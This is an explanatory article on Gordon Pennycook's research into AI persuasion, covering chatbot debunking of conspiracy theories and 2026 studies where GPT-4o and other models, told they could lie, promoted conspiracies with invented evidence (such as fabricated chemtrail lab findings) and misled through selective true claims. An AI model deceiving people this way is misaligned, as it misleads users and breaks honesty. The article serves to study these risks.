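# Gordon Pennycook's view that AI persuasion can both correct and spread falsehoods

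## What did Pennycook's chatbot experiments find?

Gordon Pennycook is a psychologist at Cornell University who studies reasoning and misinformation. Much of his work supports the idea that people hold false beliefs more because they have reflected too little or had poor information than because they want the beliefs to be true. With the psychologist Thomas Costello and the cognitive scientist David Rand, he ran experiments in which short conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The chatbot used a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and can hold a written conversation. Pennycook has said since 2024 that the same ability could spread falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, showed that LLMs can raise belief in conspiracy theories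 as well as lower it.

Conspiracy theories, which explain events by the secret plots of powerful people, are a hard case for Pennycook's idea. Many psychologists think believers dismiss contrary evidence because their beliefs give them a feeling of control, certainty or uniqueness. Costello, Pennycook and Rand proposed a more mundane reason why arguing against conspiracy theories had so often failed in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Science, September 2024). Committed believers tend to know a lot about their theory, much of it wrong, and two people may believe the same theory on different evidence, so a rebuttal written in advance misses most of any one believer's evidence. An LLM can draw on a large store of facts to answer each person's particular evidence.

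### The 2024 experiment

The participants were Americans from an online survey panel. Each described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, summarised the theory in one sentence, and the participant gave that sentence a belief score from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only the 2,190 people across two studies who had described an actual conspiracy theory and given it a score of 50 or higher.

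Participants were then randomly assigned to a debunking group or a control group. In the debunking group, the model received the participant's theory, reasons and belief score, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them out of the belief. The control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Each conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. Participants then rated their belief in the theory again. In the first study, they did so twice more, after ten days and two months.

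Rand gave an example of the kind of argument involved in an interview with The Wall Street Journal. People who think the September 11, 2001, attacks were an inside job often point out that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel beams. That is true, but the beams did not have to melt for the buildings to collapse. Steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees, and a weakened frame can fail.

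In the first study, belief fell 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). Scores dropped by 21% from their starting level in the debunking group and by 1% in the control group. These percentages measure how far scores fell, not how many people changed their minds. For example, someone who began at 80 and fell by 20% would end at 64. By a stricter measure, 27.4% of the debunking group finished below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they no longer leaned towards believing their theory, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

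The first study opened with a questionnaire about 15 popular conspiracy theories. The second study left it out, in case it had suggested theories to participants. The gap between the groups was 12.3 points, and belief in the debunking group fell by 19%. In a smaller supplementary study, with less attentive respondents from another supplier, the gap was 11 points.

Belief did not measurably return in the two follow-up surveys. About 14% of participants did not complete them, so Costello and colleagues also calculated the effect on the pessimistic assumption that all of them had returned to their original belief. The effect was still 12.7 points. This evidence of durability comes only from the first study.

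Average belief in the 15 popular theories, most of which had not come up in conversation, also fell slightly, by about 3 points, and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. In the second study, people who had been through the debunking said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that pushed their theory. Their stated willingness to join a protest supporting the theory did not change significantly, though few had wanted to join one before the debunking.

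The model could have got these results by making things up, so the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to rate all 128 claims in a small sample of the thousands of conversations. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. The researchers also had an unplanned second check, because 1.2% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. The model did not significantly reduce belief among these participants, and this result differed clearly from the one for false theories, although the group was so small that the estimate is very imprecise.

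Costello told Bittel, in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, that the effect was four to five times larger than the team had expected, so they re-checked all the data. The standardised effect (the difference between groups divided by the spread of scores) was 1.15 in the first study and 0.79 in the second. In a pooled analysis of 273 earlier results, the average was 0.16. This comparison somewhat overstates the chatbot's advantage, because much of the earlier work had other aims, such as making people resistant to conspiracy theories in general.

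### The expression of concern

The re-checking missed some errors. In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal looks into them. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the rules for screening participants differed between the analysis code and the article, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. These faults would have made some of the published figures hard to reproduce. The authors investigated, told the journal and supplied a corrected analysis, which they said matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

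Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who was not part of the team, told Retraction Watch for its article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, though he gave no figures. These experiments are stronger evidence that the effect is real than any reanalysis of the old dataset, because faults in that dataset could not affect the new data.

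In September 2026 the team posted corrected files to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. Belief still falls by about 20% on average, and the drop still lasts two months. The correction is the team's own, not a ruling by Science. By the team's account, the errors were in record-keeping and do not change the main finding.

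### Tailored evidence

In these experiments, "tailored" evidence means facts chosen to answer the reasons a person has given for believing a theory. The model's instructions varied only in the participant's theory, their reasons for it and how strongly they believed it, not in traits such as age or personality, which a political campaign might use to tailor its messages. Pennycook told Neuroscience News that earlier debunkers had to guess what people believed, whereas the AI could respond to each person's specific arguments. He told MIT Sloan that evidence matters more than researchers had thought, "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs".

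In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, including Pennycook, Costello and Rand, later applied the method to anti-Jewish beliefs. Rand described one exchange to The Wall Street Journal. A participant claimed that Jews control the media, and the chatbot listed major media companies that Jews do not own. The participant then cited Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The chatbot replied that Meta is a publicly traded company with institutional investors and a board, and that Mark Zuckerberg does not control it alone. The participant's belief score fell from 89 to 20. A leaflet could not have responded to the point about Meta in this way, because the participant raised it only after the chatbot's first answer.

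Still, a chatbot is patient and polite and takes the person seriously, and any of these might be what changes minds. In *Just the facts*, a follow-up from the same line of work, researchers tried to separate the possible causes by running eight versions of the debunking conversation with 1,297 people. Belief fell in versions where they told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, invited participants to debate it, kept its answers short, or had it offer information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only in the version where the model had to persuade without presenting counterevidence.

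That null result is the best evidence that facts caused the change in belief. The same researchers also found that reasoning was the only one of the model's tactics that statistically accounted for the change, and that people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. These two findings support the same conclusion more weakly, since people are not always good judges of what persuaded them. Participants who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for reasons against one's own view, changed their minds more, as Pennycook's account of belief would predict.

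The chatbot's tone seems to matter little. Rand told the newspaper about experiments, not yet written up at the time, that compared affirming, neutral and condescending versions of the chatbot. The affirming and neutral versions worked equally well. The condescending version did somewhat worse when people knew it was an AI, but worked just as well when they thought they were talking to an expert. The effect also does not depend on people trusting a machine to be impartial. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, showed that the debunking also works when participants think the AI is a human.

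### Conspiracy theories about unfolding events

If debunking works because of the facts it presents, it should work less well when few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in the days after two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Pennycook was again a co-author. The analyses covered 472 people with conspiratorial views about the Trump shooting and 1,042 with such views about the Kirk shooting. Some talked with a debunking chatbot, this time one of Google's Gemini models. Others read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event, and the rest debated cats versus dogs with the chatbot.

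The debunking conversations lowered belief by about 7 points in both cases compared with the conversations about pets. That is roughly half the effect of the 2024 experiment, but more than one might have expected in the Trump case, when almost nothing was known about the attacker. There the model relied less on evidence than it had with older theories, and more often urged caution while little was known, asked people what would support or undermine their suspicions, or pointed them to credible sources. After Kirk's death, when more information was public, it argued much as it had about the older theories.

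This complicates the claim that facts are what change people's minds, but does not overturn it. The researchers counted pointing out that nobody has any evidence for a plot as an argument from evidence. They also suggest that beliefs only a week old may not yet be firmly held, and that a new theory's supporters have little evidence to defend it with. The Trump result therefore fits a broader reading, in which good reasons change minds and established facts are the most common source of those reasons.

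Comparing the chatbot with the fact list also partly tests whether facts have to be tailored to each person's reasons. The chatbot lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list did in the Trump study, and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk study. But a conversation differs from a list in length and in the effort it requires, as well as in tailoring, and Costello and colleagues leave it to future work to vary only the degree of tailoring. So the evidence that facts are necessary is stronger than the evidence that they have to be tailored.

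The evidence that this scepticism carried over to later events was weaker. When a gunman was found near Trump two months afterwards, people who had been through the first debunking were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. The larger, preregistered Kirk study found no such effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later. The model also made errors about recent news, wrongly telling people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered.

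### Where belief held

In the 2024 experiment, belief in the control group fell by 1% in the first study and 3% in the second, although nobody had argued with the participants. Like everyone else, they had written out their theory and their reasons for believing it, and some may have found their case weaker once they wrote it down. Comparing the groups already accounts for this decline. However, the experiment cannot show how much belief people lost while writing, because they gave their first rating only afterwards.

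The 2024 conversations had less effect on the most committed believers, which is a more serious limit. Among participants who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, the conversations lowered belief by 5.8 points, less than half the average effect, with a confidence interval that extended almost to zero. These participants were also people who take online surveys for money. Costello and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested members of conspiracy groups, and getting such people to talk to a chatbot is a separate problem.

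The team put a public version of the chatbot online as DebunkBot. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from visitors who finished a conversation and agreed to share it. About 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common pattern was to start at a certainty of 100 and stay there. Many of the visitors' messages were a few words long, and some were flat refusals such as "im not convinced". The percentages cannot be compared with those from the experiments because there was no control group, the visitors were mostly Democrats and unusually well educated, and some were surely joking.

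Dollman also tried the chatbot, arguing that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory, and found it evasive until he asked for the most damaging piece of evidence against that view. He thought it was too reactive and let the believer set the terms of the debate. If he is right, tailoring has a drawback, because a model that answers only the reasons a person gives may never present its strongest evidence.

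## What has Pennycook said about the promise and the danger?

When *Science* published the debunking study in September 2024, Pennycook presented it to reporters as good news about people more than about AI. In Semafor's *Conversations with AI chatbot significantly reduced conspiracy beliefs* (2024), he said commentators had written a lot about the post-truth world, "but evidence does matter". He said in The New York Times' *This Chatbot Pulls People Away From Conspiracy Theories* that the work overturned a lot of what researchers had thought about conspiracies. In Star Tribune's *AI can debunk conspiracy theories better than humans, scientists find*, he called it the most uplifting research he had ever done. The University of Southern California reported that he also thought the approach could undermine other beliefs based on poor evidence.

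Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, told Semafor that the study misrepresented existing theories and confused the cure with the cause. Facts might weaken a belief that arose from a psychological need, just as a painkiller relieves a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of painkillers. Jaron Harambam, a sociologist at the University of Amsterdam, argued that facts had only a small effect on deeply held beliefs, so social and political factors must matter more. Both objections challenge Pennycook's account of why people believe conspiracy theories. They do little to weaken his later warning about misuse, which requires only that evidence can change a belief, whatever caused it.

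Semafor's reporter also found a problem with the debunking itself. She gave the chatbot passages about Operation Northwoods, a real Cold War proposal to win support for a war on Cuba by committing terrorist acts against Americans. The chatbot agreed that the plan had existed, but argued that the episode showed democratic oversight at work because nobody had carried the plan out. Costello, not Pennycook, answered for the team. He said it was not ideal for the chatbot to take such a position, and suggested it might have been trying to do its job by steering her away from a conspiratorial view of government in general. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a chatbot can start from facts and still push someone towards a debatable political conclusion, even when nobody intends to mislead.

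### The November 2024 podcast

Pennycook gave his clearest early account of the danger in the Behavioral Design Podcast's *Misinformation Machines with Gordon Pennycook* (2024), a two-part interview with one part released before that year's American presidential election and the other after. In the second part, he called fact-checking and debunking a "Band-Aid solution". A debunker has to find the right rebuttal and get it to the people who saw the falsehood, some of whom will always be out of reach. A chatbot helps find the right rebuttal. Pennycook suggested that people could open the debunking chatbot on a phone and hand it to a relative at Thanksgiving. Admitting a mistake to an AI carries no social penalty, unlike admitting one to a relative after years of argument.

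He then raised the risk of misuse himself, saying that someone could build an AI to convince people of falsehoods, though he was not sure it would work as well. He said it is easier to persuade someone that the Earth is not flat than that it is, because it is hard to construct a good argument for something so plainly false. He expected claims that are less fringe to be more open to abuse, and he wanted more research. He compared the technology to a bomb that psychologists had not built, and said their job was to work out "how big the radius is".

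His doubt follows from the study's main finding. If facts are what persuade people, the side with more good facts should have an advantage. That advantage shrinks when the facts are few or disputed, and Pennycook allowed for this when he mentioned less fringe claims. It also shrinks if the AI can make up evidence and the listener cannot tell. He said less about this possibility, perhaps because he did not expect it from the model he had used, GPT-4 Turbo. He told the Behavioral Design Podcast hosts that the model would not generate falsehoods, at least not on purpose.

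The evidence for that remark was thin. The fact-checker had rated claims from conversations in which the model argued against conspiracy theories that were nearly all false, so the ratings could not show what the model would do if told to argue for one. In a later study, Pennycook and his colleagues told GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to promote conspiracy theories. The paper is one of three he co-wrote that are listed on the page *Gordon Pennycook* by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's guardrails, the training and rules that make a model refuse or limit harmful requests, did little to stop the model from promoting the theories.

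The podcast hosts also asked him whether AI had done more good or harm on misinformation. He answered about information in general and said the good was outweighing the harm. People were using AI to look things up, he said, and most AI products had good filters and didn't make up much. He said deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) had caused much concern but had rarely had real consequences. He was much more worried about people with huge audiences who repeat obvious falsehoods and don't suffer politically for it.

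He was also calm because falsehoods are easy to make without AI. In the first part of the interview, he gave the example of a rumour that schools were providing litter boxes for teenagers who identify as cats. He thought the rumour came from a school that kept cat litter in case a shooting trapped pupils in a classroom. Russian interests had also funded American influencers without telling them what to say, because the influencers were already saying what their funders wanted. He said AI makes it easier to produce falsehoods in bulk, but he did not think it made them catchier.

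This is a good argument about headlines and social media posts, but it does not cover the danger he raised in the second part. Readers can't get answers to their doubts from a headline. Before LLMs, a person had to spend time patiently arguing for a false claim and answering someone's objections, so doing this for millions of people was impractical. The debunking experiments suggest that AI adds most in this kind of conversation.

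Pennycook was more concerned about what he called inauthentic behaviour, such as bots that pass for people and influencers who say whatever will get them views. Both distort people's sense of what everyone else thinks, which is already poor. In one of his studies, 8% of the sample believed that the massacre at Sandy Hook, an American school, had been staged, and on average they guessed that 61% of people agreed with them. Bots could make such errors worse by making a fringe view look popular, even if their arguments persuade no one.

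### His forecast about AI

At the end of the second episode, the hosts asked for his most controversial opinion about AI. He said he did not think it would lead to the end of everything. He was sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He thought AI's abilities were already reaching a plateau, and that further training was starting to require unreasonable amounts of time and energy. He predicted that people would be using fairly similar AI in ten years, but added that he might turn out to be "hilariously wrong".

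Progress since then has gone against the forecast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and has kept doubling every few months. Pennycook's ten years run until 2034, but the plateau he thought he already saw in 2024 was not there.

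This mistake doesn't undermine his warning about persuasion, which never depended on better models. When one of the hosts suggested that existing systems could do harm without becoming AGI, Pennycook replied that harm would come from people using the available tools for bad ends, not from an AI that becomes conscious and takes control. This claim depends more on the failed forecast. An AI carrying out a long task on its own might mislead someone because that helps finish the task, even though nobody asked it to. This possibility falls between the two he described and is less dramatic than an AI taking control. It is easier to dismiss if AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2024.

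### The October 2025 statements

In October 2025, Pennycook, Costello and Rand made the hopeful case in a joint article, arguing that "facts aren't dead". The same month, Pennycook gave a more guarded version in an interview on Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast.

Carroll brought up Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. Some users ask Grok to confirm their conspiracy theories and get angry when its answers contradict them. Pennycook said that developers can influence a model's answers, and that Musk had done so. He added that making Grok's answers match Musk's views had taken a lot of work, because "reality is a constraint" on any model whose training has some connection to reality.

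In 2024 he had argued that the facts limit what a persuader can plausibly say, and here he argued that they also limit what a model tends to generate. Both limits make a propagandist's work harder but not impossible, and a rich owner can pay for the extra work. The constraint also matters less to someone who doesn't need to retrain the model. In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues instructed existing models to argue for a conspiracy theory and told them they were allowed to lie.

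Carroll hoped that truth would win, because people have to deal with the real world and only true beliefs help them do so. Pennycook said he would like that to be true, and thought people had evolved so that it generally is. But he feared that in some situations "power may overwhelm the truth". Propaganda works, he said, because people have no "divine access to the truth". They can know only the information that reaches them, so anyone with enough control over that information can strongly influence what they believe. He thought that, for the same reason, getting good information to people can undermine propaganda.

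He also thought that true claims have a harder time getting attention. He told Carroll that it is harder to be interesting when reality limits what you can say, and he had made the same point on the Behavioral Design Podcast to explain why dubious stories spread so well. So in his view, honest persuaders have an advantage once an argument is under way, but they have more trouble getting anyone to listen. The debunking experiments tested only the argument itself. He told Carroll that a chatbot that approached strangers on the internet might need to be polite just to keep them talking.

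### Statements from 2026

In May 2026 Pennycook talked about his older brother, who believes in conspiracy theories, on Question Everything's *Can a Chatbot Convince Conspiracy Theorists of the Truth?* (2026). Pennycook has tried without success to change his brother's mind. According to the programme, the chatbot experiment changed Pennycook's mind about conspiracy theories and the people who believe them.

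He had described one of these arguments in 2024. His brother distrusted the mainstream media and preferred a man on YouTube. Pennycook pointed out that a journalist can lose their job for making things up, whereas nobody can fire the YouTuber, who has a strong incentive to say extreme things. His brother replied that the man doesn't lie. Pennycook still thought people should ask who is speaking and what the speaker wants from them.

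Pennycook made his main 2026 statement on the danger jointly, in a paper on promoting conspiracy theories. In its introduction, Costello and eight co-authors, including Pennycook, wrote that "persuasive capacity is fundamentally dual-use", meaning that the same ability serves helpful and harmful ends. They first released the work in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The July 2026 version has a more hopeful title, which says that AI can promote conspiracies "unless it is truth constrained", meaning instructed to persuade only with accurate information.

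His statements had also become more precise about what makes an AI dangerous. In 2024 he had treated the model's unwillingness to lie as fixed. In a July 2025 paper, he and researchers at FAR.AI distinguished between a model's ability to persuade people and its willingness to try, both of which AI persuasion requires. The debunking experiments had shown that models can persuade people. Their willingness depends on how the company trains them and what the user asks for, so it can differ from one model to the next.

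### The argument behind his statements

Pennycook has not set out his view as a formal argument, but his statements fit together into one:

1. People change their beliefs in response to evidence, including evidence from a chatbot.
2. During a conversation, they cannot check most of that evidence.
3. Whoever builds or instructs the chatbot can control what evidence it presents.
4. So what people believe after the conversation depends on who controls the evidence.

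Pennycook has said since September 2024 that people respond to evidence. On Mindscape he said this works in both directions, so good information can lead people out of a conspiracy theory "by the same mechanism" that drew them in. He also said there that controlling information means influencing belief, but he was talking about propaganda in general. Applying that remark to chatbots requires combining it with his 2024 warning that someone could build an AI to spread falsehoods.

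The claim that people cannot check the evidence as they talk is an inference. Pennycook comes closest to it when he explains why people lose arguments with relatives who believe conspiracy theories. The believer jumps from one obscure claim to the next, a tactic known as the Gish gallop, and nobody can look up an answer to each one in time. Pennycook praised the debunking chatbot for being able to answer a dozen claims within seconds. But a person who receives a dozen claims from a chatbot that quickly cannot check each one in time either.

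Pennycook's own experience with the chatbot is an example. He told the Behavioral Design Podcast hosts that he had found the official account of Jeffrey Epstein's death a little fishy, though he had never looked into it, so he asked the chatbot about it. He thought it gave him pretty good information, but he could not remember it by the time of the interview. His advice to think about the speaker's motives would not have helped much either, since people who talk to a chatbot seldom see its instructions.

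The weakest step is the move to the conclusion, because people who cannot check a claim may still notice that an argument is bad. Costello and colleagues cite research showing that strong arguments move people more than weak ones, and Pennycook's flat-Earth example relies on the same idea. If he was right in 2024, control of the evidence matters, but the truth limits how much anyone can do with it. That limit disappears if invented or carefully selected evidence is just as convincing to a listener who cannot check it.

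## Is AI as good at spreading falsehoods as at correcting them?

In the 2024 experiments, the chatbot only argued against conspiracy theories. To find out whether an LLM could also persuade people to believe them, Costello and colleagues ran four studies with 3,996 Americans for the 2026 paper that Pennycook co-wrote with researchers at FAR.AI. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory with a model instructed either to lower their belief in it (debunking) or to raise it (which the researchers called "bunking").

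The researchers acknowledged that falsehoods might even be more persuasive than the truth, because a model that isn't limited to true claims can make whichever claims sound most convincing.

### How the studies worked

Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure. The simplest design would have been to debunk believers and bunk sceptics, but those groups differ psychologically in many ways, so any difference in the results might have come from the people and not from the arguments. Participants described a theory they could imagine being true or false and gave reasons on both sides. An LLM checked that their answers showed real doubt, and anyone who failed could try once more. The researchers kept only people with a belief score between 25 and 75, and assigned them at random to bunking or debunking.

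Participants could send up to ten messages but sent four or five on average. The bunking instructions told the model to argue as a confident expert and make the most compelling case it could. Except in Study 3, they also allowed it to invent evidence. The debunking instructions were the same with the goal reversed, so the debunking model could invent evidence too.

None of the studies had a control group, so the results are changes from participants' starting scores. If belief fell slightly on its own, as it did in the 2024 control groups, the results would slightly overstate the effect of debunking and slightly understate the effect of bunking.

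The researchers also measured whether the model followed its instructions, which they called compliance. They used a method from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), another paper Pennycook co-wrote. An LLM reads the conversation and judges whether the model tried to persuade in the assigned direction, regardless of success. These judgements matched those of human coders 84% of the time. To measure truthfulness, the researchers had other models pick out the specific factual claims in each conversation. A model with web access then scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false.

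### Results of the four studies

The table gives the average change in belief score, in points.

| Study | Model | Participants | Bunking | Debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o with a truth constraint | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 | 1,272 | Rose with the first three; −14.0 with GPT-5.2 | Fell |

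In the first two studies, bunking and debunking changed belief by about the same amount, and the small differences were not statistically significant. The standard model, which had OpenAI's guardrails, tried to promote the theory in 97% of bunking conversations, about as often as the model without them.

Costello and colleagues put the distinction between willingness and ability into a formula:

P(AI deceives a person) = P(AI acts deceptively) × P(AI persuades the person, given that it acts deceptively)

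With GPT-4o the first probability was close to 1, but Study 4 showed that it can vary greatly between models. All four models in that study had their developers' default safety settings and received the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 both raised and lowered belief. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and lowered belief slightly more than GPT-4o had when GPT-4o was trying to lower it.

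Willingness also depends on the topic. In a February 2026 follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Pennycook and his co-authors tested whether models would argue for things like radicalisation and child sexual abuse. GPT and Claude models almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories in Study 4. A model's refusal to recruit for terrorists is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse to promote a false story about an assassination.

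### A conversation about chemtrails

One participant was unsure whether the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, rating their belief at 49 out of 100. The chatbot endorsed the theory at once. It referred to classified documents and said that independent laboratories had found barium, aluminium and strontium in air samples. It also described harm to people's health and to wildlife, and sympathised with the participant's growing anger. The participant first remarked that the spraying seemed to affect more than behaviour, and later wrote that "everyone needs to stand up and help with change". Their belief score rose to 99, then fell to 10 after a second conversation in which a chatbot corrected the false claims.

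In Study 1, belief rose by 40 points or more in 8% of the bunking group and fell by that much in 16% of the debunking group. Smaller shifts were more common with bunking. Bunking mostly persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to abandon theirs. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in the changes that matter most. But they found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, and it may be partly because the debunking group started at 55 on average, which left more room for scores to fall than to rise.

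### Corrections and posts

Everyone in the bunking groups received a correction before leaving. They first read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim. In Study 1, belief fell by about 18 points and ended 6 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it ended 3 points below where it had started.

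This is encouraging evidence that people can recover from AI persuasion, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The correction came within minutes, from a model that had access to the first model's exact claims, and the researchers had just told participants that they had probably heard falsehoods. People who are misled outside an experiment rarely get any of these advantages. Some of the effect of the bunking also seems to have remained after the correction. People who went through debunking alone ended 12 or 13 points below their starting level, much lower than those who went through bunking and then a correction. This comparison is rough, because the correction had a narrower aim than the debunking.

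The researchers corrected everyone immediately, so they could not measure how long the effect of bunking lasts. The effect of debunking lasted at least two months in the 2024 experiment, but testing whether bunking lasts as long would mean leaving people misinformed for two months, which would be unethical. The claim that the two are equally powerful therefore applies only to the minutes after a conversation.

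In Study 4, the researchers asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share each one. Five LLMs rated the posts without being told which group the writers were in. The researchers multiplied each post's stance by the writer's willingness to share it, so a strongly worded post counted for little if its writer was unlikely to share it. On this measure, debunking worked better than promoting the theories, possibly because people worry about looking foolish if they publicly repeat a theory they have only just come to believe. However, the main analysis gave the four models equal weight and included GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories, so part of the difference may reflect what that model wrote rather than how people respond to falsehoods.

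### What people thought of the chatbot

Participants rated the bunking chatbot more favourably than the debunking one. In Study 1, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for debunking) and reported that more of what it said was new to them (6.2 out of 10, against 5.1). They also found it more collaborative. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but it rose more after bunking. Study 2 produced the same pattern.

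The differences are modest and have an innocent explanation. Participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the debunking model had to contradict them while the bunking model could agree. The bias ratings are more worrying. After several minutes of conversation, the two groups on average rated their models as about equally unbiased, even though the bunking model was allowed to invent evidence. This supports Pennycook's argument about who controls the evidence.

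Bunking also affected beliefs that had not come up in the conversation. It raised participants' scores on a general questionnaire about conspiracy theories, and debunking lowered them.

### The truth constraint

In Study 3, the researchers no longer let the AI invent evidence and instead told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, an instruction called the truth constraint. This cut the effect of bunking by more than half and left the effect of debunking almost unchanged.

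Telling the model to respect the facts worked in two ways. First, the model sometimes stopped promoting the theory. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Costello and colleagues reported that it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of bunking conversations. Often it began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. This is close to what Pennycook meant when he said on Mindscape that reality constrains a model, although here it did so only after someone had given the model that instruction.

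The arguments also became less convincing. Even when the model followed its instructions, bunking moved belief about 3 points less than debunking in comparable conversations. The confidence interval ran from just above zero to 6 points, so the size of this advantage for truth is uncertain.

Study 3 is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. The researchers did not preregister it separately, and they label its results exploratory. They compared its participants with those in Study 2, who were about eleven years older on average, instead of randomly assigning people to a model with or without the constraint. Age alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because it would have to weaken bunking without affecting debunking. The study also changed two things at once, so it cannot show whether withdrawing the permission to lie would have been enough.

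Bunking kept some of its effect under the truth constraint because a model can mislead people without saying anything false, which psychologists call paltering. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that air samples contain aluminium without mentioning that ordinary soil dust contains it too. Under the constraint, claims in the bunking conversations averaged 90 out of 100 for accuracy, against 91 in the debunking conversations, yet belief in the theories still rose. Paltering also occurred outside Study 3. In each of the first three studies, the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 8 to 13 points.

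A fact-checker who rates claims one at a time will therefore miss much of the problem. The 2024 fact-check had the same limit. It showed that the model had not made up its evidence, but not that the model had chosen its evidence fairly.

### The election experiments

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested how far the method works outside conspiracy theories by trying it before three national elections. Pennycook and Rand led the work together. Most political persuasion concerns choices on which reasonable people disagree, so such tests cannot show directly whether truth has an advantage.

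In the American experiment, 2,306 people said which policy issue or personal quality mattered most to them in the 2024 presidential election, and explained their views. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers instructed it to be respectful and stick to facts, and it could search the web. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) said that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the paper's supplement, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral, and revealed its instructions afterwards. This matters because people may be more sceptical of a chatbot when they know it is taking a side.

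Waldron (2026) reported in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that, in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger figure is about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. Among 1,530 participants in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, the bots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) noted that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

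The comparison with advertisements is between one conversation and one advertisement. Campaigns can show an advertisement to millions of people who didn't ask for it, but a chatbot conversation requires someone willing to talk. Rand made this point to Waldron, calling that requirement a high bar to clear.

The experiment closest in design to the bunking studies concerned a 2024 ballot measure in Massachusetts to legalise psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues assigned 193 people without strong views to a bot that argued for either a yes or a no vote. The two groups ended up 22.7 points apart, compared with about 25 points between the bunking and debunking groups in the first two conspiracy studies. Undecided people therefore seem to move about as far on a conspiracy theory as on an ordinary political question. People with strong views moved less. Compared with a control group, the bot arguing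 for yes shifted strong opponents by 14.8 points, and the one arguing for no shifted strong supporters by 5.6.

As in the debunking experiments, the effect relied on factual claims. In Canada, the gap between people who had talked to opposing bots was 10.0 points when the bots could use facts and 4.2 when the researchers told them not to. In Poland, it shrank from 9.9 to 2.2. Withholding participants' personal details from the bots made much less difference, reducing the Polish gap by a statistically insignificant 1.6 points. The bots could still respond to whatever people wrote, so this result is better evidence about targeting by personal traits than about answering people's reasons.

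Most of the bots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the bots supporting the right-leaning candidate made inaccurate claims more often. Pennycook compared this pattern to what people share on social media. The difference in average accuracy was 22.5 points out of 100 in the United States, about 6 in Poland and about 2 in Canada. The researchers found the same American gap in twelve other models when they had them write opening messages.

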